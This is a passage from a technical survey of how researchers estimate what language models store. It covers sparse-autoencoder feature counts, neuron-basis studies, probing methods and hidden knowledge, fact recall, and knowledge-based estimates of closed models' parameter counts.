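With 12 million live entries, the threshold is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries. Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection with Zipf's law, by which the n-th most common item is about n times rarer than the most common one. If concepts follow that law, the number found grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary, so the count depends mainly on the size the researcher chose.

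The autoencoder's training text resembled the model's, so the experiment cannot show whether the rare concepts were weakly represented in the model or too rare for the autoencoder to learn. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features, but they thought it quite likely that they had found only a small fraction.

### One model, many dictionaries

If the model had a definite list of features, we might expect larger dictionaries to stop improving once they had found every feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on one layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768. The table shows five of them. In the last column, 100% means the model predicts text as well from the rebuilt states as from the originals, and 0% means it predicts as badly as when the states are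 replaced with zeros.

| Entries in dictionary | Entries active per token | Reconstruction error | Prediction quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The error was still falling when the dictionary reached 98,304 entries, 128 times the width of the model. Some of the extra entries in a larger dictionary capture new information, and others divide up what a smaller dictionary already had, which Bricken and colleagues called *feature splitting*. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake entries with no counterpart in the smallest.

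Leask and colleagues separated the two cases by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. The error fell if an entry held information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the combined dictionary was representing the same thing twice. New information mostly came from entries whose directions were unlike any in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, including an entry that responded to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 were largely new versions of entries in the smaller dictionary.

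Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a larger dictionary may have nine, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty is lower with nine entries. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1, the penalty for a blue square is 2λ with two entries and only about 1.4λ with one combined entry. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, a dictionary could have 200 entries or 10,000 for the same network with the same knowledge.

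To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The reconstructions explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, but a language model given descriptions of the parts could pick the right original entry from five options 73% of the time.

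Researchers who use sparse autoencoders can accept these results, because a dictionary does not have to be complete or unique to be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes the autoencoders as a valuable tool. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are made of features or features are just a convenient description, but they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features exist beyond any single model. Recurrence is less certain for individual entries. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for 22 safety-related entries from the smallest Claude dictionary in the largest one and found only seven in a related form, though one reader's tally of a hand-picked list is weak evidence about the dictionaries as a whole.

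### Error and curved families

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its states. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could contain a great deal of knowledge, because a feature's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance, as Lampinen and colleagues showed. Knowledge could also be missing from the rebuilt states even if the model predicts text well from them. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that someone could destroy 95% of GPT-4's internal circuits without changing its output very much, because the remaining 5% might be enough for the most common cases. Similarly, the 2% of prediction quality that the largest GPT-2 dictionary loses could come from many rare facts that each matter in only a few texts.

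Some features also don't fit into a list of separate directions. In GPT-2, the states for the days of the week form a ring, in order. The ring occupies two dimensions, but a dictionary can cover it with any number of entries. If ten entries are spaced evenly around it and only one is active at a time, the nearest entry is up to 18 degrees away and leaves up to 10% of the squared length unexplained. A hundred entries reduce this to 0.1%. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points on a circle and found that adding entries kept reducing the loss slightly. A single curved family of features could therefore take up many entries in a large dictionary without adding any concepts.

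Researchers at Anthropic reply that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions if the features still add together in the same way. But anyone counting features would have to decide whether the days of the week are one feature or seven. A model that stores the order of the days holds the same information either way.

### Features in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with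 random weights.

A transformer with random weights stores no knowledge from text, yet an autoencoder trained on its internal states can find many features that look meaningful. These features may reflect structure already in the text. Few passages mention Rwanda, and a random network still turns different words into different states, so an autoencoder can find a direction for texts about Rwanda even though the network has stored nothing about the country. The random layers may also add some of this structure.

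Some entries from trained models are much harder to explain in this way. Templeton and colleagues found one that was active on the names of computer functions that performed addition, even those that did so by calling another function. When they raised the strength of this entry while Claude 3 Sonnet processed a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model's output was 3, with an explanation that the function returned a sum. This is good evidence that the entry corresponds to something the model learned and uses.

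Such tests examine one dictionary entry at a time, whereas a feature count covers millions. The usual summary scores often fail to separate learned entries from those that a random network would also produce. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. At a minimum, researchers would need to compare a feature count with a matching count for a random network, and the difference would still depend on the dictionary size they chose.

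### Neurons as the unit

A model has a definite number of neurons, but that number doesn't seem to be a count of its features. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward layer. For each token it computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed direction, multiplied by that number, to the hidden state. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues described a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

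Several groups returned to neurons in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder entries do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the state at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

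These results make neurons more attractive for studying how a model works, but the number of neurons still does not measure its knowledge. A designer sets that number before training, so an untrained network has as many neurons as a trained one. Some neurons also represent broader concepts than others. Cammarata trained image models over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small model might have a single neuron for cars, where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends on which weak activations are included and what counts as "one thing". Autoencoder users also have to decide what counts as one thing when they pick a dictionary size.

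Bricken and colleagues had already given a reason to expect neurons that respond to several concepts, even without superposition. Suppose four cases are equally likely, each calls for a different next token, and a network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one case, the network predicts that case perfectly but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits. If it responds to two cases, the network must always guess between two tokens, but the average loss is only 1 bit, so training favours a neuron that responds to two cases.

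One could instead count the neurons a model needs for each token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

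Within a family, this measure increases with model size, as it should if the argument from representations is right. The relationship is much less consistent between families. The Granite model with 2 billion parameters needed about 121,000 neurons per token, while the OLMo model with 7 billion needed about 105,000. Unless the Granite model stores more knowledge than an OLMo model over three times its size, the count depends on something other than stored knowledge. A larger model may also need more neurons because it has more layers.

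The Anthropic team that built the Claude dictionaries no longer has a complete inventory of features as its main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that the team had moved away from its long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into components. It now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons include an urgent need to monitor and investigate current models, so the decision does not prove that an inventory is impossible.

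### Facts as links between features

A complete list of features would still leave out most facts. To say which country Lyon is in, a model needs a way to represent Lyon, a way to represent France, and weights that connect the first to the second. If a model has one feature for each of 1,000 cities and 200 countries, learning which country each city is in means storing 1,000 × log₂ 200, or about 7,600 bits. If we changed the weights so that the model assigned every city to the wrong country, its 1,200 features would not change.

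Experiments by Basareh and colleagues show that the number of concepts a network needs is only loosely related to the number of facts it learns. Two networks each learned 9,216 facts, but one needed 208 concepts (entities and relations together) and the other needed 9,217. The number of concepts differed 44-fold, while the information in the facts differed by less than a factor of two.

Arora and colleagues identified small sets of neurons in language models that map a city to its state. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact. A single neuron can also serve several facts. One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the model's internal state both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking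 passwords. Because neurons and facts do not correspond one to one, dividing up the neurons would not give a count of facts.

Links can also survive when a model stops using them. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

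The possible links between features far outnumber the features. Twelve million features form about 144 trillion ordered pairs, and each pair could be linked by more than one relation. The weights limit how many of these links a model can store, while the number of features hardly matters. If the model with 1,000 cities also learned which country each city trades with most, it could store up to 7,600 more bits without adding a feature for any city or country.

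## Facts that can be read from hidden states but are not stated

A fact stored in a network's weights can affect its hidden states. When a network that stores Lyon's country processes a question about the city, the weights add information about France to the hidden state, even if the network then writes "Belgium". Researchers look for such information with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a chosen property from hidden states. A probe tests for one property whose correct value the researchers already know, whereas someone has to interpret the entries of a sparse autoencoder afterwards.

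The simplest probe is linear. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is one more number, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers collect states with known labels, adjust w and b on some of them, and test the probe on the rest. High accuracy shows that the labels can be predicted from the states. But the probe has also learned from its training labels, so it may supply part of the answer itself.

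### Checking what the probe adds

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared each probe with a copy trained on a meaningless control task. The real task was to label every word with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents this as the standard way to tell whether a probe's accuracy comes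 from the hidden states or from the probe's own capacity.

A second check measures how much training the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies the prequential code described earlier to the labels. In the notation of *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), slightly simplified, the code length is

L = t₁ · log₂ C − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

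The first t₁ labels take log₂ C bits each, where C is the number of possible labels, because no probe has been trained yet. A probe trained on all the earlier blocks then encodes each new block. For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, if a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after seeing 100 of them, the total is about 237 bits. If a probe needs 500 labels to reach that probability, the total is about 576 bits, although the two probes end up equally accurate.

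*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead builds the limits of the probe into the definition of information. Its measure, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses, is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V is a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the shortest average code length for the labels Y that any predictor in V achieves when given the states X, and H_V(Y) is the shortest without the states. If balanced yes-or-no labels take 1 bit each to encode without the states and 0.3 bits with them, the states hold the difference, 0.7 bits of usable information per label. An encrypted message can contain a great deal of Shannon information about an enemy's plans but almost no usable information for a reader without the key.

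### What the question leaves out

Pimentel and others raised a more basic objection to probing. A network computes its states from the sentence by a fixed rule, and no computation can add information about the thing it started from. For a property T of a sentence S and the states R, this *data-processing inequality* says that

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is Shannon's mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the two sides are equal if different sentences always produce different states, which is almost certain. BERT's states therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. By this standard, a probe's success on grammar reveals nothing that BERT has learned.

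The usual reply is that a network can make information easier to use without creating any. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that usable information can increase from one layer to the next without violating the data processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a formal definition of ease of extraction. Even so, a probe for grammar measures how easy the network has made it to extract information that was already in its input.

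Arbitrary facts are different because the answer is not in the question. If somebody asks for Maria Keller's phone number, the question says nothing about the digits to anyone without the table. The network computes its state from the question and its weights, so the inequality becomes

I(number; state) ≤ I(number; question and weights)

For a table of random numbers, the question contributes no information about the digits, so any information about them in the hidden state must have come from the model's weights. This holds only if the probe was trained on other people's numbers, because otherwise it could have memorised Maria Keller's number.

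Real facts are more predictable than random digits. A book with a Portuguese title probably has an author with a Portuguese or Brazilian name, and a probe trained on thousands of other books could learn to favour such names. A probe can therefore predict unseen facts because the model's weights store them or because they follow patterns that many facts share, and an experiment has to separate the two.

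### Predicting what a model can answer

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested whether a hidden state shows how much a model knows about a person, place or thing. They gave the model "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They averaged the hidden states at the name's last token across three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. A linear probe used this average to predict what share of questions about the named subject the model would answer correctly.

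The test used 3,472 names, with about five questions for each, and the researchers evaluated the probe on names it had not trained on. Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, its predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, which means they accounted for about 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy between names. The number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page, a simple measure of fame, correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32.

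Similar probes predicted how much of a generated biography would be true, with correlations of 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and 0.77 for Pythia 12B. Fame may explain more of these correlations than the raw page counts suggest. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithm of the counts, the correlation for Vicuna's biographies rose to 0.65, almost the same as the probe's. The probe had the higher correlation in every other comparison.

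The researchers also trained a LLaMA2 model further on Wikipedia articles about some of the subjects. The probe's scores for those subjects rose, while scores for others tended to fall. The score therefore rises when the weights gain facts, as a measure of stored knowledge should. But the probe learned to predict the share of questions the model answers correctly, so its score estimates the knowledge the model expresses.

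Such probes partly detect how hard a question is for any model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own states or those of a different model that had read the same question. For two of the three models tested, another model's states worked about as well as the model's own on factual questions. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so a sign that one would fail usually applied to the other too.

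Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now predicted its success about 5% better than another model's states did, in all nine combinations of model and data set. On mathematics, they had no advantage. The difference is small, but it is better evidence than overall accuracy that the states carry information about what a particular model has stored.

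### Answers ranked first but never generated

Gekhman and colleagues went further in *Inside-Out* and asked whether a model's states can identify a correct answer that its output does not give. They defined knowledge by ranking. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect candidate answers and gave every candidate a score. Then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

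The same formula works for any scoring method. *External* scores use only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, while *internal* scores can use its hidden states. If an internal score gives a higher K than every external one, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives three kinds of score for Gemma-2-9B: the probability that the model generates the answer, the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked, and a score from a linear probe.

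| Candidate | Correct? | Generates it | Calls it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight. It gave every candidate a probability below one half, so it would have rejected them all as a yes-or-no test, but K depends only on the order of the scores.

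The full study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each generated 1,000 answers to every question, and another language model graded them against the reference answer. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to ranking, for example, 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. It was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than using the probability of generating it, and Llama's gap was small largely because asking worked so well for it.

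In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% after excluding questions where the model generated another correct wording or gave the reference answer a probability of 1% or more. Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The questions about spouses had more than 200 different wrong candidates on average, and a random ranking of that many would put the right answer first about once in 200 questions.

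Recognising an answer takes less information than producing it. Suppose a network has stored only the last four digits of a ten-digit phone number, which is 13.3 bits instead of 33.2. It cannot state the number, but a probe that uses those four digits to compare the number with 200 random wrong ones will rank the right one first 98% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues call ranking the right answer first perfect knowledge, but it shows only that the weights hold some information about the answer, and they may not hold all of it.

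### Whether the probe supplied the advantage

The probe had an advantage over the external scores because it trained on 2,000 questions of the same four types, while the external scores involved no training. However, the probe is unlikely to have learned the answers from those questions. The researchers removed any training question that also appeared in the test. For spouses, they also removed training questions about anyone who was the answer to a test question, because these could give the probe a clue to the other half of the couple. Halving the training data to 1,000 questions hardly changed the results, as expected if the probe was learning a simple, general way to read the states.

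The researchers also trained the probe only on questions the model had answered correctly, using one correct and one incorrect answer to each. If they had included questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to recognise familiar questions, which would not help it rank candidate answers to the same question.

The probe could have learned to give higher scores to answers that simply look like reference answers. In its training data, every correct answer was the model's first choice and matched the wording of the reference answer, while the incorrect ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which produces less likely text. Doing so would help the probe most in the cases where the researchers had added the reference answer by hand.

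*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. The researchers asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, and measured how often probes scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one. One probe reached 96.2% with the premises and 81.7% without them, so much of its success came from the wording of the conclusion. Giving a probe only the candidate answers would similarly show how much of the gap in *Inside-Out* comes from the form of those answers.

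Villuri and colleagues also dispute how hidden this kind of knowledge is. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, half of which called for "no", so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96.4% of the time, but the difference between the output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 88.7% of the time. The model answered "yes" every time only because this difference was always positive. When the researchers raised the cut-off above zero, accuracy rose to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe beat the output scores by less than one percentage point.

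A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because moving it does not change how the candidate answers are ranked. When they asked the model whether an answer was correct, they also used its output scores in much the same way as Villuri and colleagues did. The two results may differ because logic questions contain everything needed to answer them, while an obscure author's name has to come from the model's weights. A better prompt might also narrow the gap in *Inside-Out*. The study's definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three external scores.

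### Missing facts and failed recall

When a model answers wrongly, it may not have stored the fact, or it may have failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded nearly all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). Failures to recall encoded facts became more common with size, peaking at 40% when the models answered without intermediate reasoning. In this family, adding parameters increased the number of stored facts faster than it improved recall of them.

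Obscure facts are especially hard to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the famous ones. An estimate of stored knowledge based on direct answers would therefore miss a larger share of the obscure facts.

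GPT-5 also scored higher when a question asked for the item that came second in the original text (82.9%) than when it asked for the first (74%). In multiple-choice tests, however, the reversed questions, which asked for the first item, were no harder for any of the 13 models. Since the models could recognise the answer in both directions, their weights must hold some information that links the two items either way.

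The test of encoding behind these results is lenient, because the original passage, typically about 100 words, might help the model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers when they selected the facts.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer. Across 16 open models, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers to English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Random first tokens lowered accuracy.

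A hint can also let a model guess a fact it hasn't stored. If a model has learned only that the 1900 Olympics took place in a European capital, the letter P makes "Paris" an easy guess. A ten-digit phone number would be a better test, because the first digit supplies only 3.3 bits, and the other nine digits, which contain 29.9 bits, would still have to come from the weights.

To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a place. They tried each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's, using only pairs where the model had considered the two tokens about equally likely. Four models were more confident in the text that followed the correct token in 60–67% of cases, against 50% by chance. This is evidence of a modest amount of stored information, so many of the corrected answers may still depend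 partly on the hint.

### Reasoning before answering

Current models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but could not directly recall, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If reasoning mainly helped the models guess, the two rates should be closer. The difference could also arise if a model that lacks a fact tends to lack the related facts it could deduce it from, but the questions were simple and did not need several steps.

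*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question and counting how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for all three models and sometimes almost doubled it. Guessing can inflate this measure, since a model that guesses correctly one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one correct answer in a hundred attempts. But reasoning also improved the accuracy of single answers.

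Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which *Inside-Out* also drew its questions from. The repeated sentence contains no facts, so the additional correct answers must have come from the model's weights.

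The content of the reasoning also helps. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the name right. When the researchers switched reasoning off again and supplied the list without the tenth king, the model gave the correct name, but filler text of the same length did not help. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because harder questions lead to more errors in both the recalled facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

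Even reasoning models do not retrieve every fact they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default they do not reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved their access to stored facts. A score on a factual test therefore depends on the prompt, the reasoning and the training for recall, even when the facts in the weights are the same.

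### A lower bound without a total

Correct answers give a lower bound on stored knowledge if we subtract those the model could have guessed or worked out. On a test with four options per question, a model that gets 40% right may have known only 20% of the answers and guessed the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Wrong answers do not give an upper bound in the same way.

Reasoning, hints and probes can each raise the lower bound on stored knowledge by revealing facts that direct answers miss. When a probe doesn't find a fact, the model may still store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the question may not have brought it into the hidden state. Probes also cover only the facts that researchers thought to test.

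The amount of information that a probe reveals is small compared with what a model could hold. In *Inside-Out*, the probe ranked the answer first but the model never generated it for 9% of 1,700 questions, or 153. Picking one answer out of about 200 takes 7.7 bits, so if every question had that many candidates, these answers would demonstrate about 1,200 bits of stored information. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters has room for 16 billion bits. To estimate the total stored from what a probe reveals, researchers would need a list of everything the weights might contain, which they have only for invented facts.

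## Estimating a model's size from the obscure facts it knows

Obscure facts allow a stricter version of the argument from outputs, because a model cannot reach them by reasoning. If it gives 1810 as the founding year of Eliot, Maine, and the right years for many other such towns, its weights must hold information about those dates. A weight can hold only so much, so a model that recalls F unrelated facts of b bits each, without outside help, needs at least

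N ≥ F · b / c

parameters, where c is the most bits that one parameter can store. Anyone who can put questions to a closed model can use this inequality, since it does not involve hidden states or token probabilities.

Applied directly, however, it gives a very small estimate. A year from the past two centuries carries about 7.6 bits. A model that recalled 1,400 such years would demonstrate about 10,700 bits of knowledge, which some 5,400 parameters could store at 2 bits each. To prove that a model has at least a billion parameters, researchers would need evidence that it knows about 260 million such years. They could get this evidence by testing a random sample, if they had a list to sample from. If a model correctly answered 60% of a sample from a list of a billion years, it would know roughly 600 million of them, which would take 2.3 billion parameters to store.

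Published methods instead compare a closed model's score with the scores of open models of known size. Their estimates reach trillions of parameters, but they depend on the closed model resembling the open ones, which the inequality does not require.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, built *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* from 1,400 questions. Wikidata, a public database of facts, supplied 557 of them. Another 345 asked for a computer scientist's research field and a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. GPT-5 wrote 401 more, and the rest were written by hand or carried over from earlier drafts of the test.

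Li used six "landmark" models of increasing ability to sort the questions into tiers. A question went into a tier if that tier's landmark answered it correctly and the next weaker landmark did not. Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidates that a weaker landmark answered correctly and a stronger one missed. Each tier has 200 questions.

| Tier | First landmark to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | The capital of Norway |
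| 2 | Qwen 2.5 (7.6 billion) | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | The founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 (235 billion) | The founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion) | The founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | The country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

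In the first version, from April 2026, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half a point for naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail. A model's accuracy, A, was the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to 89 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.147 · log₁₀ N + 0.132

N is in billions. A model with one billion parameters therefore has a predicted score of 13.2%. If N counted single parameters, the same model's predicted score would be an impossible 145%. The line fits the open models well, with an R² of 0.917. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li turned the formula round:

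N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

A score of 60% gives an estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters, and 65% gives 3.3 trillion, so five more points multiply the estimate by about 2.2 and ten more points by nearly five. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which led to a widely shared estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

### The re-analysis and the revised version

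Two researchers reproduced these results with Li's code and published a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong. They found that the code set every negative tier score to zero, although the scoring method described in the paper allowed negative tier scores.

Recording negative tier scores as zero helps small models most, because they tend to guess when they don't know. Suppose a model gets 20 of a tier's 200 questions right, gets 160 wrong and declines the other 20. Its tier score is −70%, but the code records 0%, which raises its average over the seven tiers by ten points. Raising small models' scores makes the fitted line flatter, so each extra point at the top adds more parameters to the estimate. After the corrections, a five-point difference changed the estimated size only about 1.5-fold.

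The re-analysis also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about researchers who share a name with another published researcher. Others, such as one about the highest peak in Bangladesh, had several defensible answers or an outdated one. The check for shared names was automatic, so some of the flagged questions may have been sound. There was not enough time to check every remaining Wikidata question by hand.

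With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The fit became looser, with an R² of 0.815, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5.7 in each direction. The researchers present the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices, and do not offer 1.5 trillion as the model's probable size.

Li accepted the criticism in a reply on the forum and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code, data and website in about four days. Li also listed results for different combinations of penalty, floor and reference models, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the paper should have given a range instead of a single number, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

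The revised version drops the penalty, so a wrong answer scores zero, just like a refusal. No tier score can then be negative, and the floor has no effect. Li also removed or repaired faulty questions, keeping 1,311, and fitted the line to 93 open models, with an R² of 0.910. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% interval extends about 3.2-fold in each direction. The estimates below are in trillions of parameters:

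| Model | First version | LessWrong re-analysis | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates are too high because a question entered tier 6 only if that model had answered it. The revised estimate is lower than the re-analysis's for Claude Opus 4.7 and higher for the other two models. Opus often declines to answer, and it loses its advantage over models that guess when mistakes aren't penalized.

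The revised paper shows that the penalty for wrong answers can change which model is estimated to be larger. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 is estimated to have 2.2 trillion parameters, about four times as many as Opus 4.7. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, the estimate for GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and the one for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion. Both scoring methods fit the open models about equally well, so the fit gives no strong reason to prefer either order. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to tune.

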